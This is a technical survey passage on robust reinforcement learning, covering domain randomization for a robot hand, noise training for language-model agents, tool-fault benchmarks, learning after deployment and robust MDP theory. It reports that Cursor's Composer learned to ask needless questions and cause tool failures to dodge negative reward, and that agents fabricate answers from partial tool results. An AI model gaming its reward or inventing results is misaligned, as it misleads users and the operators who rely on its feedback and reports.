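In domain randomization, the designer lists the uncertain settings of a simulator, such as friction, mass and signal delay, as a vector $\lambda$. Each training run uses settings drawn from a distribution $P_\phi$, often just a range for each setting. The agent learns the policy with the highest average return over the draws:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P_\phi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda,\pi}[G]\,\big],$$

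where $P_\lambda$ stands for the transition probabilities under the settings $\lambda$. Nobody has to believe that real friction follows $P_\phi$. The hope is only that the real machine will resemble some of the draws. But the distribution still determines how much each failure counts.

Suppose a robot hand can learn a fast grip that scores 20 in most simulated worlds but 0 when the fingertips are in the most slippery tenth of their range and the motors are in the slowest tenth of theirs. If slipperiness and motor speed are drawn independently, this happens in 1% of worlds, so the fast grip averages $0.99 \times 20 = 19.8$. Training selects it over a careful grip that scores 19 in every world. However, slipperiness and motor speed are properties of the particular machine, so a hand with fingertips this slippery and motors this slow will fail on every attempt, not just 1% of them.

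Wear may also cause both faults together. If the same tenth of machines had both, the fast grip would average only 18, and training would select the careful one. The choice between the grips therefore depends on whether the designer drew the two settings independently, and the designer may have done so only for convenience.

### Ranges that widen automatically

Choosing the ranges manually is slow, and a robot project at OpenAI automated it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy moved the fingers to make those turns without dropping the cube.

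Their method, automatic domain randomization, gives each setting $\lambda_i$ a uniform distribution between a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$. Both limits start at the value measured on the real hand. From time to time the algorithm picks one setting, fixes it at one of its limits, draws all the others at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough such results, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the algorithm moves the limit outward by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, it moves the limit inward. Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of the resulting distribution by its entropy per setting,

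$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of settings. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s².

The comparison of policies used the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target orientations. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand, and a trial ended after 50 successes, a drop or a timeout.

| Training | Entropy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
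|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the policies trained with hand-set ranges and those trained with the "large" automatic ranges, because both trained for the same time with the same network. They did about equally well in simulation, but the policies trained with automatic ranges had almost five times as many successes on the real hand. The two biggest runs also had far more computing time, so wider ranges alone may not explain their lead.

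On the Rubik's cube, the best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves out of the 43 needed for a full scramble. It completed the full scramble in two of ten trials and half of it in six. These trials used a cube with internal sensors. When cameras read the face positions instead, the average fell to 12.8 and no trial reached the full scramble. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months.

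Akkaya and colleagues then disturbed the real hand in ways they had not used in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still perform several moves under each disturbance, but they did not count successes, so it is unclear how much performance it lost. The glove is also less novel than it looks, because it changes friction and surface geometry, which training had varied. Randomization can protect against an unforeseen disturbance if its effects resemble those of the settings varied in training.

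Automatic widening does not solve the problem with the two grips. When the algorithm fixes the fingertips at their most slippery, the motors are slow in only a tenth of the draws, so the fast grip averages 18. If the threshold were 15, the algorithm would widen the range further. Because it tests each limit separately and relies on an average, it can miss a failure that occurs only when two settings are extreme at once.

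### Noise training for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents have adopted the same approach, but they expose the model to bad instructions and broken tools instead of varying friction and gravity. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained with both. The developers kept every task solvable, started with mild disturbances and made them more severe once the model performed nearly as well with them as without. The benchmarks cover customer-service tasks (Tau2Bench) and errands such as ordering food or booking travel (VitaBench).

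| Test | Before this training | Training without noise | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| Tau2Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| Tau2Bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training with noise did not lower scores on the clean tests, and it raised them on the noisy ones. But the model trained this way still lost 30% of its VitaBench score and 24% of its Tau2Bench score when noise was present. On Tau2Bench, training without noise raised the clean score by 8.3 points but the noisy score by only 3.4.

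*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several Meituan researchers, explains how the amount of noise matters. The researchers had smaller models attempt each task 64 times and disturbed at most half of the attempts. In the disturbed attempts, users became vague, contradicted themselves or added irrelevant details, and tools returned errors, cut-off results, false information or clutter. For each type of noise, the training program measured the gap between the success rates of clean and disturbed attempts. When the gap fell below 0.05, the program made that noise more frequent and more difficult.

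The learning algorithm reinforces an attempt according to how far its reward $r$ lies above the average for the same task:

$$\hat A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Chen and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ separately for clean and disturbed attempts. Suppose half of the attempts are clean, 80% of the clean attempts and 20% of the disturbed ones succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With one mean and standard deviation for all attempts, every success would have an advantage of $\hat A = (1 - 0.5)/0.5 = 1$. With separate ones, a disturbed success has an advantage of $(1 - 0.2)/0.4 = 2$ and a clean success has 0.5, so the disturbed success has four times the weight.

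They removed parts of the method in turn, using an 8-billion-parameter model on delivery tasks. The full method scored 21.5 when tested with noise and 22.25 without it. Training without noise lowered these scores to 16.0 and 21.25, while keeping the difficulty constant lowered them only slightly, to 20.0 and 21.5. Putting noise into every training attempt gave 13.25 and 14.75, which is worse than training without noise. This may be why random failures in 10% of tool calls did so much harm in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, which kept no attempts free of failures and did not raise the failure rate gradually.

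Some of the same researchers built the noisy benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, and its noise also consists of unhelpful users and faulty tools. The gains therefore show that an agent can learn to cope with familiar kinds of noise, but they are much weaker evidence that it can cope with new kinds.

### Faults without an error message

Benchmarks from 2026 show that agents miss tool faults more often when the faulty result looks normal. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, analysed 1,694 runs across six models and 24 tasks, each with either one inserted fault or none. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. Some of these reports do not reflect real detection, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where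 the tool had worked. As with the stuck sensor, the wrong value arrives in the usual format, so the format does not reveal the fault.

Kraishan also ran each model twice on the same task without any fault, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%, while a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value did not. However, the measure could miss harm from wrong values because it covers only what the agent did to its environment, and an agent can leave every file correct and still tell the user a false number.

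Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated the visibility of a fault from its duration. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tasks. These were the average recovery rates when the instructions warned of possible tool failures:

| Fault | Goes away on a retry | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result without an error message | 28% | 18% |

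The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion rate from 7% to 43% when tools returned wrong results that a retry would have corrected. The model completed 71% of tasks when there were no faults. Kraishan, by contrast, found that asking two Claude models to check each result did not improve detection. Zhu and colleagues gave more specific instructions, which said that tools might fail and described ways to recover, but their models and tasks also differed from Kraishan's. An operator also needs to know roughly what to warn about to write a specific warning.

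Larger models do not automatically close this gap. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on fault-free tasks but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery. The models came from several companies, so they differed in more than size, and newer models may do better.

Partial tool results are especially risky. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that they led agents to make up answers in as many as 38% of cases, whereas agents that were refused outright usually admitted failure. Having a second language model compare the agent's claims with the tools' output reduced the fabrication. This check applies whatever caused the fault, so it depends less on having foreseen the fault in training.

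### Working out which environment this is

An agent that could find out how its own machine or tools behave would not need to be ready for every possible variant. Engineers have long done this by system identification, which means estimating a system's settings from measurements. They send the same commands to the real machine and to the simulator, and choose the settings that bring the simulated positions $\hat q_t(\lambda)$ closest to the measured positions $q_t$:

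$$\hat\lambda = \arg\min_\lambda \sqrt{\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(q_t - \hat q_t(\lambda)\big)^2}.$$

The thermal model of the overheating legged robot came from this kind of fitting. Akkaya and colleagues also fitted their simulated hand to the real one, but they first had to change the simulator. In the old version, the two outer joints of a finger always moved by about the same amount, while on the real hand one bends before the other. Fitting only adjusts the settings of an existing model, and no settings could reproduce the real motion, so they added simulated tendons and pulleys.

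A policy with memory can do something similar while it runs. The OpenAI hand used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. Although no one trained it to estimate physical quantities, after a few seconds of handling the cube, a small separate network could predict from this summary, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. For the cube's mass, which matters less for the task, the accuracy was 50–60%, little better than guessing.

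Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the policy used such information by running 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand repeatedly flipped the cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When they disabled a random joint partway through, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell as the policy adjusted, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start. They suggest that the network's earlier inferences may have become fixed, or that it may have needed more time.

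In another test, changing the physics in the middle of a trial caused more failures than erasing the network's memory and leaving the physics alone. After the change, the policy was still acting on a confident estimate of the old physics, which did more harm than having no estimate. The policy was also more likely to drop a cube early in a trial, before it had learned how the cube behaved.

An agent can use an explicit test for change to decide when to discard its old estimate. Such a test takes many steps, so it is too slow to prevent the harm from a single disastrous step. Suppose each step's reward has a standard deviation of 1, and a fault lowers the mean by 0.5. A monitor that averages the last 64 rewards has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. An alarm threshold halfway between the old and new means is two standard errors from each. The monitor then gives a false alarm in about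 2% of windows before the fault and misses the fault in about 2% of windows that fall entirely after it. If the fault lowers the mean by only 0.1, the same reliability requires a window of 1,600 steps.

The agent must also encounter a change to detect it. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) changed the rules of small grid worlds without notice after the agents had learned them. In one world, lava that used to be deadly became safe and opened a shortcut. DreamerV2, which learns a world model, never found the shortcut. Balloch's system, WorldCloner, keeps an explicit list of rules about how the world works and revises it when a transition contradicts a rule. WorldCloner found the shortcut faster than PPO did. When the key that opened a door changed, DreamerV2 adapted sooner than WorldCloner. In that world, an agent following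 its old plan discovers the change as soon as the door stays shut.

### The case for learning after deployment

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed agent should go on updating its policy for as long as it runs. They limit this claim to what they call measurable deployment. In such a setting the agent cannot find or represent the best policy for everything it may meet, but it still receives a trustworthy reward. A program that has solved checkers has no reason to keep learning. For most other deployed agents, they say, the environment keeps changing for four reasons:

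- The agent's own actions change it, as when recommendations alter a user's taste.
- Outside forces such as seasons, wear or new regulations change its dynamics.
- The people in charge change the goal and therefore the reward.
- New situations arise that training did not cover, including rare and very costly events.

If every policy eventually becomes outdated, an agent that settles on one gives up reward it could have earned by learning. This follows easily from their definitions. The practical question is whether the benefits of learning after deployment outweigh its drawbacks, and on this question they point to two commercial systems.

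One system that keeps learning after deployment is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor, the company behind it, says that the system handles over 400 million requests a day and that it releases new models to users throughout the day. Frequent releases are necessary because the learning method, a policy gradient, estimates how to improve a policy from the results of that same policy, so each update makes the old data stale. A cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In September 2025 Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, but saw fewer useless ones.

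The other system matches drivers with riders at Lyft. Sending a driver across town changes which drivers are available for the next request. In 2021 Lyft introduced an algorithm that updates its estimates of these effects from live results. Behdin and colleagues cite Lyft's figures of over $30 million in additional revenue a year and millions of additional rides. Lyft tested the algorithm by switching between it and the old one in live operation, which provides stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

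Both cases show that live feedback is valuable, but neither separates the benefit of continuing to learn from the benefit of learning from real users at all. To separate them, one could freeze a copy of the Cursor or Lyft policy after some months of live learning and run it alongside the version that keeps learning. Behdin and colleagues made this comparison in their simulation of a rusting joint, and the frozen copies fell behind. But the rust built up gradually and its effect always showed in the reward, conditions that favor continued learning.

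They also concede that regular retraining by engineers is a form of adaptation, but object that people then decide when and how the agent learns, and may react late. Cursor's system blurs this distinction because it learns from its users all day, but through a series of releases.

### When feedback misleads or comes too late

Continued learning depends on the reward, which may be missing or wrong. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can be scored precisely in the factory but gets little feedback in a home. They admit that a failing sensor can corrupt the learning signal. A false reward does not change a frozen policy, but a policy that is still learning moves towards whatever that reward favours, so anyone who can influence the reward can exploit the learning process.

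The agent can exploit the reward too. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, Cursor also retrains its coding agent Composer on live use and releases a new version every five hours. Users' dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, but the model learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. It also learned to cause tool failures, an irregularity that agents normally have to cope with, because broken tool calls spared it a negative reward.

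A policy that changes is also harder to test. Engineers can examine a frozen policy for months, but a system that updates every two hours produces over 4,000 versions in a year of continuous operation. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy in a changing world isn't safe either, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over. This is sensible, but the fallback has to work in whatever situation made the learning policy fail. The fallback is usually a fixed policy itself, so engineers still have to make a fixed policy robust.

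Frozen policies, which engineers train offline and do not update during use, have worked well in demanding settings. Behdin and colleagues themselves mention stratospheric balloons and tokamaks, which hold hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion research. They attribute such successes to environments that were stable or easy to simulate, or to deployments too short or too localized for much drift. That seems fair, and it suggests that the length of a deployment matters as much as its difficulty. A fixed policy can also respond to any change it can observe, so a balloon's policy doesn't need to keep learning just because the winds change.

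A policy for OpenAI's robot hand lost that stability after the equipment was updated. It had averaged 18.8 successes with the block in an earlier project, but only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again on the new setup. They suspect that their changes to the hardware and the simulation caused the drop. The policy had trained with domain randomization, but the manually set ranges did not prepare it for a later version of the same laboratory's robot.

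Continued learning has a more basic limit for rare disasters. An agent that learns only from experience cannot learn from an accident until one happens, and if the first accident destroys the machine, the agent cannot learn from it at all. Even long experience may not include a rare accident. If the chance of an accident is one in 10,000 at each step, there is a 37% chance that none will have happened after 10,000 steps.

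Even when the machine survives, the setting that lets an agent follow gradual change can make it forget the accident. Many learners update their estimate $V$ of an action's value after each reward $r$ by

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V).$$

A constant step size $\alpha$ gives recent rewards more weight, which let the agent in the rusting-joint test adapt with $\alpha = 0.1$. Suppose an action normally gives a reward of 0 but gives −100 once in a thousand uses, so its true average value is −0.1. With the same step size, an agent whose estimate was 0 before the accident lowers it to −10 afterwards, a hundred times the true average. If the agent keeps using the action without further accidents, the estimate is back near −0.1 after 44 uses. After 100 uses it is −0.0003, close to the value the action would have if accidents never happened. With a smaller step size, the accident would affect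 the estimate for longer, but the agent would adapt to the rust more slowly.

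## Planning for the worst model in a set

A planner can prepare for an accident that has never happened, unlike an agent that learns only from experience. In a robust MDP, the set of possible models includes some in which the accident happens, and the planner maximizes the return under the least favourable model. The designer has to choose which models belong in this uncertainty set and how freely the worst case may differ from one state to the next, but doesn't have to assign probabilities to the models.

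Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace the approach back to 1973 and credit its modern form to work published in 2005 by Garud Iyengar and, independently, by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. They also give the optimizer's curse as a reason to use the approach even when the environment never changes. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 5, and the estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is about 6.5 on average, so a planner that picks that action overestimates its value by about 1.5 on average. In a sequential problem, such errors affect every step of the plan.

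### The robust Bellman update

The standard way to solve an ordinary MDP is value iteration. It keeps an estimate $v(s)$ of the best return obtainable from each state and repeatedly improves it using the estimates for the states that might come next:

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

The robust version replaces the nominal probabilities $\hat P$ with the least favourable ones in a set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$:

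$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_a \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to an outcome worth 10 and with probability 0.1 to one worth 0, where these values already include the reward and the discount. The ordinary estimate is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. If the set allows up to 0.1 of probability to move, the worst case moves that 0.1 from the good outcome to the bad one, and the estimate becomes $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. If another action is known to always yield 8.5, an agent using the robust update chooses it over the first action, which the agent would choose under the ordinary update.

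Each round of updates multiplies the largest error in $v$ by at most $\gamma$, as in an ordinary MDP. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size.

### Why the worst case must separate by state

The robust update finds the worst probabilities for one state and action at a time. This gives the right answer only if the uncertainty set permits all these separate choices together, an assumption called rectangularity.

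Suppose a delivery drone has to fly along two streets on a day when the wind blows steadily from either the west or the east. A west wind delays it by five minutes in the first street, and an east wind delays it by five minutes in the second, so it loses five minutes either way. But the robust update combines a west wind in the first street with an east wind in the second, so the plan allows for a ten-minute delay. No single day has that weather, so the calculation protects the drone against a model outside the set.

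Rectangularity has two common forms. Under the stronger form, an adversary can choose the worst case separately for each state and action. Under the weaker form, it can choose separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Ou and Bi explain that an adversary choosing separately for each action behaves as if it had seen the agent's action first, while one choosing for the whole state must commit before the agent acts.

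Under the weaker form, choosing actions at random can help. Suppose two actions both have the 0.9 and 0.1 odds from the example above, and the adversary may move a total of 0.1 of probability between them. If the agent always takes the same action, the adversary moves the full 0.1 on that action and the value is 8. If the agent picks between the actions with a coin toss, each change the adversary makes matters only half the time, and the value is $9 - \tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 8.5$. With separate sets for each action, the adversary could move the full 0.1 on both, so choosing at random would not help.

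Without rectangularity, even evaluating one fixed policy can be intractable. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents a short proof based on finding a round trip through a network of towns. The agent has no choices to make and earns 1 each time it is in its home town. The adversary chooses the probabilities of taking each road, under the condition that the probabilities of the roads into each town also add up to 1. To keep the return low, the adversary delays the journey home for as long as possible, and the longest delay it could hope for is a tour that visits every town once. With $n$ towns, such a tour gives a return of

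$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma^n},$$

which is 2.91 for four towns and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the roads allow no such tour, the worst-case return is higher. Anyone who can calculate the worst-case return can therefore tell whether a tour exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem. The difficulty comes from the condition on the roads into each town, because it ties together the choices made in different towns.

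A better recursion of the same kind would not avoid this. Grand-Clément proves that, for a convex set of models (one that contains every mixture of its members), the robust update gives the right value for every choice of rewards, starting probabilities and discount factor only if the set is rectangular by state. Special cases outside this class can still be tractable, but only if the rewards are restricted or the state includes extra information.

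### One problem with three guarantees

A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much these assumptions matter. From a starting state the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and moves to a good state, which pays 1, or a bad state, which pays 0. It then returns to the start and chooses again. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and action 2 with probability $1-p$, so when one action is good the other is bad. The rewards come at every second step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always reaches the good state earns

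$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{0.9}{0.19} \approx 4.74.$$

Suppose first that $p$ is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The agent tosses a coin for its first choice, and the outcome tells it which action is good. From then on it always takes that action. Whichever value $p$ has, the agent's expected return is

$$\gamma\left(\frac12 + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right) = 0.9 \times (0.5 + 4.263) \approx 4.29.$$

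No policy can guarantee more, because any first choice succeeds half the time when averaged over the two models, and the agent above earns the maximum afterwards.

Now let $p$ lie anywhere between 0 and 1, still fixed and still shared by both actions. The set then includes $p = 0.5$, where both actions are coin tosses and there is nothing to learn. Every policy earns the same under that model:

$$\frac12 \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 2.37.$$

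An agent that tosses a fair coin at every visit earns this amount for any $p$, because its chance of success is $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$. The best guarantee is therefore 2.37, and learning does not raise it.

Finally, let the adversary choose separately for each action. It sends both actions to the bad state, and the guarantee is

$$\gamma \times 0 + \gamma^3 \times 0 + \dots = 0.$$

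The designer knew that one of the two actions was good, but a set built separately for each action cannot express that knowledge.

This is how robust planning produces overcautious policies. In the last version every policy has the same guarantee, so the calculation ranks an agent that learns no higher than one that repeats a failing action forever. If there were also a third action with a guaranteed reward of 0.01 per visit, the robust planner would always take it and get about 0.05, even though a learning agent could get about 4.29 in either of the two original models. A standard robust solver would also miss the best policy in the first version, because its state-wise update gives the same value for the two models as for all their mixtures, and so returns 2.37.

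### Models that change during operation

So far the adversary has picked one model before the start and kept it, but wear, seasons and opponents change the environment while the agent is running. If the adversary in the example can switch between $p=0$ and $p=1$ before each visit, the agent can no longer use the first outcome to predict the next, and the guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37. If the adversary can switch after seeing the agent's action, the guarantee is 0.

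Grand-Clément shows that when a set of models is convex and rectangular by state, the worst-case return is the same whether the model is fixed or an adversary changes it at every step using the entire history so far. For sets that are rectangular by state and action, this holds even without convexity. A robust policy computed for a fixed but unknown model therefore has the same worst-case return when the model changes over time, as long as the model stays in the set.

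This result means that the designer does not need to know how quickly a joint will rust, or whether a gearbox will wear smoothly or in jumps. It also covers some failures of the Markov property, because an adversary that uses the history can imitate a hidden variable, such as the motor temperature of the legged robot that overheated, as long as the resulting probabilities stay within the set. But the protection is crude. If a planner uses the same set at every step, a machine expected to wear out over two years gets the same guarantee as if it were worn out on the first day.

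Sets that are not rectangular offer no such protection against change. Grand-Clément describes an example with two states, A and B, in which the agent has no choices to make and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One model always sends it to A, another always sends it to B, and the adversary may use any mixture of the two. If the agent starts in A and the mixture is fixed, the worst mixture sends it to A with probability about 0.47, and the return is about 4.99 with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the adversary can instead alternate between the two models, it can move the agent at every step, and the return is 0. A guarantee of 4.99 calculated for a fixed model would therefore not hold if the environment could change.

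### Building the set from data

Designers usually estimate the nominal probabilities from data and then include every distribution within some distance of the estimate. Three distances are common:

- Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_{s'} p(s') \log\big(p(s')/\hat P(s')\big)$, penalizes an outcome according to how much its probability exceeds the estimate in relative terms.
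- The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by how far apart the outcomes are, so the designer has to define a distance between states.

The choice of set matters most for events missing from the data. Suppose the action worth 10 or 0 could also wreck the robot, an outcome worth −1000 that never occurred in the data. For the Wasserstein set in the table, the distance between the outcomes worth 10 and 0 is 1, and the distance from either one to the wreck is 20. Each set's radius is chosen so that its estimate is 8 when a wreck is impossible.

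| Distance | Radius | Worst-case value with a possible wreck |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | −92 |
| KL divergence | 0.044 | 8 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 3.95 |

The total-variation set lets the adversary move the full 0.1 of probability to the wreck. The KL set lets it move none, because the divergence is infinite when an outcome with an estimated probability of zero becomes possible. A KL set of any radius therefore excludes unprecedented accidents. The Wasserstein set allows a wreck with probability $0.1/20 = 0.005$, which lowers the value by 5.05. This result looks the most reasonable of the three, but it depends on the chosen distance of 20.

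Statistical bounds can help choose the set's radius. If an action has two possible outcomes, 185 observations of it are enough for 95% confidence that the true probabilities are within 0.1 of the estimates. With 1,000 such state-action pairs, a standard bound requires about 530 observations of each for 95% confidence that all the estimates are this accurate. If the set contains the true model with a given probability, the robust policy achieves at least its calculated worst-case return with at least the same probability, a result that Grand-Clément includes as an exercise.

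This guarantee assumes that the agent will face the same fixed model that generated the data, so the radius covers estimation error but not irregularities. After about 18,400 observations of the two outcomes, the radius for 95% confidence shrinks to 0.01, and the set may exclude the model that describes the same machine after a year of wear. As with the miscalibrated sensor, more data narrows the set without accounting for the coming fault. To cover wear, the designer has to add a margin that cannot be estimated from these data.

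### What distributional robustness means and how much data it needs

Researchers often call these methods distributionally robust reinforcement learning, especially when the agent learns from samples of a nominal environment. Some use the term for a more complex problem, in which the transition probabilities are themselves random and the adversary picks their distribution. Grand-Clément shows that if the environment draws new transition probabilities at every step, independently for each state, only their average affects the return. If the set of possible averages is also closed and convex, the problem is an ordinary robust MDP over that set.

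The simplification fails if the environment draws its transition probabilities once and keeps them, as when a robot hand's fingertips stay slippery. The agent could then learn which model applies. Finding the best policy in this case is NP-hard, even with only two possible models, each with a known probability of one half.

One might expect robustness to require more data, since the agent has to do well under many models instead of one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) found that this depends on the distance. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, they assumed a simulator of the nominal environment that returns a sample for any requested state and action. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, an ordinary MDP needs a number of samples proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

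$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}.$$

With a total-variation set of radius $\sigma$, the number is proportional to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2 \max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}\, \varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the robust problem needs about a tenth as many samples. The adversary can always send a tenth of the probability to the worst state, so good and bad starting points differ less in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

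$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)} \approx 9.2,$$

compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. The agent needs less data partly because the adversary has removed much of what good planning could gain. For sets based on the χ² divergence, another measure of relative differences in probability, Shi and colleagues found that the robust problem can need far more data than the ordinary one.

The simulator is an important assumption because an agent that collects its own data in a well-behaved environment may never reach the states the adversary would send it to. It would then have no samples from which to learn how to recover.

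### Faster algorithms and the limits of policy gradients

Sets that are rectangular only by state are less pessimistic but harder to compute with, because the adversary divides one budget among all the actions. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) greatly reduces the computation required. Its method calculates how much of the budget the adversary needs to push the value of each action down to a given target, instead of searching over policies and probabilities together. The robust value of the state is the lowest target that the adversary can reach for all the actions within its total budget.

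In the coin-toss example, lowering one action from 9 to a target $\theta$ requires moving $(9-\theta)/10$ of probability. Doing this for both actions exhausts the budget of 0.1 when

$$2 \times \frac{9-\theta}{10} = 0.1, \qquad \text{so } \theta = 8.5,$$

the value found earlier. For sets based on absolute or squared differences and on divergences such as KL, Ho and colleagues solved robust MDPs several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers could. Their method is often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. For problems with a manageable list of states, computing time is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer the more pessimistic sets.

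Value iteration still has to update every state, which is impossible for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings. Policy-gradient methods avoid this by adjusting the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises its return. In the robust version, each adjustment requires finding the worst model in the set for the current policy. Ho and colleagues list several robust policy-gradient methods for rectangular sets. Some relax the set to make this step easier, while others solve it exactly but need more computation.

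The example with two actions shows where guarantees for these methods can fail. Let $x$ be the probability of action 1. The worst-case chance of success at each visit is then

$$\min\{x,\, 1-x\},$$

which has a sharp peak at $x = 0.5$. At $x = 0.6$ the gradient points down and at $x = 0.4$ it points up, so a method that moves $x$ by 0.2 each time jumps back and forth between the two and never reaches the peak. Smaller steps or averaging would solve this. But even a perfect search over policies that look only at the current state finds a guarantee of 2.37. When $p$ is fixed at 0 or 1, the policy that guarantees 4.29 has to remember the first outcome, so it lies outside the class being searched. When the set ties different states together, finding the worst model can itself be NP-hard, and the gradient is then no easier to obtain than the worst-case return.

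### When regularization is a worst case in disguise

Regularization means adding a penalty to the objective, usually to keep a solution simple or stable. Some penalties are equal to a worst case over an uncertainty set, which lets an agent gain robustness without searching for the worst model. If the adversary may add any error vector $\delta$ with length at most $\rho$ to the nominal probabilities, then

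$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} (\hat P + \delta)^\top v = \hat P^\top v - \rho\,\|v\|_2,$$

where $v$ lists the values of the next states. The penalty on the right takes almost no extra time to compute. Ho and colleagues credit Derman and colleagues (2021) with an equivalence of this kind for sets that are rectangular by state, but point out that the worst-case "probabilities" need not be positive or add up to 1. The result also requires a small set, with a size that shrinks as the number of states grows.

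The false probabilities can make the penalty far too large. Moving 0.1 of probability from one outcome to another produces an error vector of length 0.141. With values of 10 and 0, the penalty is $0.141 \times 10 = 1.41$, and the estimate falls from 9 to 7.59 rather than to the correct 8. If both values rise by 100, the true worst case is still only 1 lower, at 108 instead of 109. But the penalty grows to about 21, because the adversary can delete probability instead of moving it.

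The most widely used regularizer in reinforcement learning is the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for choosing its actions more randomly. With strength $\alpha$ and $A$ actions, the bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to subtracting $\alpha \sum_a \pi(a) \log\big(A\,\pi(a)\big)$ from the reward. In any one state,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a) \log\big(A\,\pi(a)\big) = \min_d \sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[r(a) - d(a)\big],$$

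where the adversary lowers the reward of each action by $d(a)$ within the limit

$$\frac1A \sum_a e^{d(a)/\alpha} \le 1.$$

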